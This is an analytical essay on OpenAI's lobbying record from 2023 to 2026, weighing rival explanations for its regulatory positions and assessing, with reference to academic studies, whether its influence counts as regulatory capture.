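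An observation favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a company trying to delay regulation would have an 80% chance of staying silent about Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, and a sincerely worried company a 40% chance. OpenAI's apparent silence in September 2023 would then double the odds that it wanted delay rather than being sincerely concerned. If both kinds of company would have had a 90% chance of signing the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI's signature would leave the odds unchanged.

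Several of the best-known events do little to distinguish between the five motives, because a company with any of them might have asked for a licence in May 2023, made voluntary commitments to the White House that July, or said it preferred one federal standard to fifty state ones. The exemption for models like GPT-4 is more useful because it counts against the wish for a barrier, but it is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish for delay.

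OpenAI's public silence about the senators' framework helps distinguish between more of the explanations. A company seeking a barrier to competitors had the strongest reason to endorse the framework, since it covered start-ups that Altman's plan would have spared. A company that feared its next models also had good reason to support it, even if it disliked the coverage of GPT-4. Microsoft endorsed the framework publicly. OpenAI may have done so privately, so its public silence is not conclusive evidence for any explanation.

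Kwon's letter against SB 1047 is the best evidence that sincere concern doesn't fully explain OpenAI's record. He wrote that frontier rules should be federal, yet he named no federal bill that could have stopped a dangerous model. The letter also limits how much adjustment to Washington can explain, because it dates from August 2024, when President Biden was still in office. OpenAI might have been preparing for a change of government, but no document shows this.

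Adjustment better explains OpenAI's tone in 2025. Peter Wildeford's main guess, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes", which had changed since 2023. According to *OpenAI Policy Plan*, a critical page by jeanne-s on a personal website, Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and later called the president's deregulatory approach "a very refreshing change". jeanne-s concedes that such gifts are common in the industry and prove nothing on their own. They are better evidence that OpenAI wanted good relations with the new government than that it gave up a policy to get them.

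OpenAI followed Washington less closely in 2026. In May it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, five months after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In June it complied with officials' restrictions on GPT-5.6 but objected publicly. By November it was proposing limits on superintelligence, although the Treasury Secretary had ruled out a pause. But Altman connected those limits to the White House accord, so he was still trying to make them acceptable to the administration.

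OpenAI's support for SB 315 also counts against the delay explanation, because the law requires yearly independent audits of models that companies are already selling. OpenAI's request in August that California strengthen SB 53 counts against it too, although the break-in at Hugging Face might have prompted that request. The break-in cannot explain the endorsement of SB 315, which came earlier. Lehane attributed the endorsement to Congress's failure to act, but that failure was not new.

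The explanation that Altman changed his mind has the least support for 2025, the year it was supposed to explain. He told senators that he had learned more about how the world works, but his only concrete example was slow product launches in Europe. Marcus took the about-face as an answer to whether Altman can be trusted. That goes further than the evidence, since people often change their views without being able to say exactly why. But OpenAI's commercial position had also changed, and that explains the timing at least as well. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes policymakers as racing against the rise of a new interest group, because an industry gains political influence as it grows in the market. OpenAI's rising spending on lobbying fits that description.

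Sincere concern and resistance to near-term rules fit the record better together than either does alone. A company can believe that its future models will be dangerous and that it can judge them better than any official. Such a company would welcome outside testers, publish its safety methods and even pause its own training, but would resist giving anyone else the final decision. OpenAI has done all of these things since 2024. It is not known to have asked for a public authority that could stop a model since the summer of 2023, apart from two general statements in 2026. In one, the company suggested an international body that could slow AI, and in the other, Altman supported legislation to slow it. The combination does not explain why Altman proposed an authority that could stop a model in the summer of 2023. He may have meant it at the time, or he may have expected that Congress would not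 act soon.

### Attempted and achieved capture

OpenAI's commercial interest in having fewer competitors is a plausible motive for regulatory capture, but it doesn't prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare careless claims of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel makes the son a reasonable suspect, but it isn't enough to convict him.

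Capture also requires a regulation. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the full definition, which covers regulation "in law or application". Congress never passed a licensing law for AI, so OpenAI cannot have captured one, though it could have tried to. Anyone who alleges an attempt doesn't have to show that policy shifted, but still has to define the public interest and show that the company meant to turn policy away from it.

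For frontier models, a usable definition might be that the government should keep models that can help someone start an epidemic off the market, while imposing the lowest possible cost on developers of harmless models. Evidence could show that a rule fails this standard, for instance because a cheaper rule would have worked as well. Not everyone would accept this definition. In 17 interviews with experts, Wei and colleagues heard 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

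By that standard, the 2023 proposal does not qualify as attempted capture. A licence with a well-chosen threshold might have served the public, and Altman gave too few details for anyone to show that his would not have. No known document shows that OpenAI asked for a licence while believing that a cheaper rule would protect people equally well.

OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 3444, the shield against lawsuits, comes closer, because the bill would have weakened the incentive to be careful with the models Altman had wanted the government to license. But there is no evidence that OpenAI saw the bill as bad for the public. The bill stalled in committee, so if this was an attempt at capture, it had failed by the end of the spring.

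Achieved capture requires all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, and none of the laws that OpenAI lobbied over clearly passes it.

| Change in policy | Did it move away from the public interest as defined above? | Did OpenAI plausibly cause an appreciable part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament dropped a clause on text that seems human-written | Doubtful: the clause covered almost any fluent model | Possible, but legislators had their own reasons to drop it |
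| Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | Arguably: the bill banned unreasonably dangerous releases | Not shown: he rejected OpenAI's main argument |
| New York removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act | Arguably | Possible: one report credits OpenAI with influence, but other companies lobbied and the governor wanted to match California |
| California allowed some federal standards to replace SB 53's | Doubtful: the federal standard must be similar or stricter | Likely in part: OpenAI had asked for something broader |

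The RAISE Act is the strongest candidate for regulatory capture. A legislator's notes or a marked-up draft could show whether OpenAI had asked the governor to remove the ban. Even if it had, the capture would probably be weak, since New York still has a law on frontier models.

All of these changes made rules lighter or easier to follow. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter write that the old picture of powerful firms capturing regulators to build barriers is "increasingly difficult to reconcile with the world as it is". OpenAI's record fits their view. If its influence has harmed the public, it has more likely done so through weak protection than through a lack of competitors.

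### What scholars have found

Research on industry influence over AI policy also gives more support to the explanation that OpenAI wanted to soften regulation than to the explanation that it wanted to raise barriers to competitors, but very little of this research examines OpenAI separately. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked experts how companies were influencing American policy. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in nine. As an example of selective release, one expert cited how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

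No expert thought companies were then trying to achieve capture by influencing how regulatory institutions were designed, which is surprising if Altman had proposed a new agency for that purpose eight months earlier. But the interviews took place before OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The experts also disagreed about why companies ask for regulation. One thought that some firms sincerely put public safety first, while another thought that large companies support rules to look good when their competitors are behaving unpopularly. OpenAI's record does not rule out similar explanations.

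Companies can also influence regulation through their safety work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) analysed company documents, laws and earlier research to see how technical practices might steer governments towards voluntary rules. They describe a circular argument in which companies present safety tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards, but too new for lawmakers to base binding rules on, so the next step is always more research. Yew and Judge quote OpenAI's 2023 reply to a government request for comment, which called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and urged the government to help the field mature.

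OpenAI could have delayed regulation this way, and Altman's failure to give Senator Kennedy a list of tests with pass marks is consistent with that. But OpenAI also asked for licensing in writing that year, so it was not then using the immaturity of the tests as a reason to avoid binding rules altogether. Both halves of the argument can also be true, because a company may learn enough from an imperfect test to add a safeguard, while a court would need a much clearer standard to punish a company for failing one. Anthropic made a similar argument about SB 1047 and still gave the amended bill lukewarm support. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety practices are ineffective, and they cannot determine with their method why a company adopted them.

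*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to gather. If companies would report dangerous incidents only when legally required to, a government that waits for reports before requiring them may wait a long time.

The philosophical case for suspicion does not depend on any company's conduct. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and describes the injustices that captured rules might create, according to the abstract reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Dickinson cites Metcalf for three reasons why capture is a risk: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three apply to Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, and they show only that a company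 in OpenAI's position could capture a regulator, which leaves open whether OpenAI tried.

Leach's study of the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings is closer to the original controversy, because Altman testified at the first of them. Leach classified the 21 witnesses and searched 15 hours of testimony for recurring stories about AI and the role of government. The speakers came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The study is good evidence of whom the senators heard and which assumptions were common at the hearings, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI accomplished there. Altman was only one of the witnesses, and a senator who repeated the industry's assumptions may have held them before the hearing.

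An industry that dominates regulators through expertise would probably also cite a lot of research in its official comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), using 2,664 substantial comments submitted to ten federal agencies in 40 consultations. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know.

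That result does not clear OpenAI, because the study compares types of commenter and a single company could differ from the average. A company with private access to officials may not need heavily footnoted comments, and Altman could call the Commerce Secretary directly. An agency's reference to a comment also does not show that the comment had influence. In a study of 854 federal rules cited by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

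Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the most damning of the recent studies, and called for the public to treat the problem as an emergency. Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues had cautioned against concluding that American AI policy was already captured. The difference is partly one of definition. Birhane and colleagues count the methods that companies use, such as arguing that regulation stifles innovation, whereas Carpenter and Moss also require a change in policy and evidence that the industry caused it. OpenAI's warnings about China and state rules would probably count under Birhane and colleagues' broader definition. News articles are also more likely to report lobbying that looks scandalous.

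### What public positions leave out

OpenAI may not have had a single motive. Its apparent change of mind may be the result of one group of employees losing an internal argument to another. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued for strict oversight, and so did *Frontier AI Regulation*, which OpenAI staff helped to write. The board briefly fired Altman that November, and critics such as Saunders and Kokotajlo left the company. Kwon wrote the letter against SB 1047 in 2024, and Lehane wrote the voluntary scheme of 2025. By 2026 OpenAI had a different chief scientist, Pachocki, who was arguing for restraint.

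OpenAI's investors also had a growing stake and needed a return on it, whatever Altman believed about the risks. Brockman's personal donations to a campaign against state rules show how hard it is to separate individuals from the company.

Opposing a particular bill is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) complains that writers he likes and admires call for targeted rules against AI catastrophes but often oppose the bills that would create them. If people outside the industry do this, companies could also find fault with every bill, as Barrett predicted, without any plan to delay regulation. SB 1047 had real weaknesses, including its treatment of open-weight models. But OpenAI differs from a sincere critic of the bill in that it offered no amendments, whereas Anthropic did.

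Finally, Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it seems, because one of the two sources they cite is a 2023 article by Perrigo, apparently the investigation that revealed OpenAI's European white paper. Counting both their claim and the white paper would mean counting the same document twice. Private records could also help OpenAI. Its silence on Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework is the most telling one in the record, but private records could show that its staff urged the two senators to pass the framework in the autumn of 2023.
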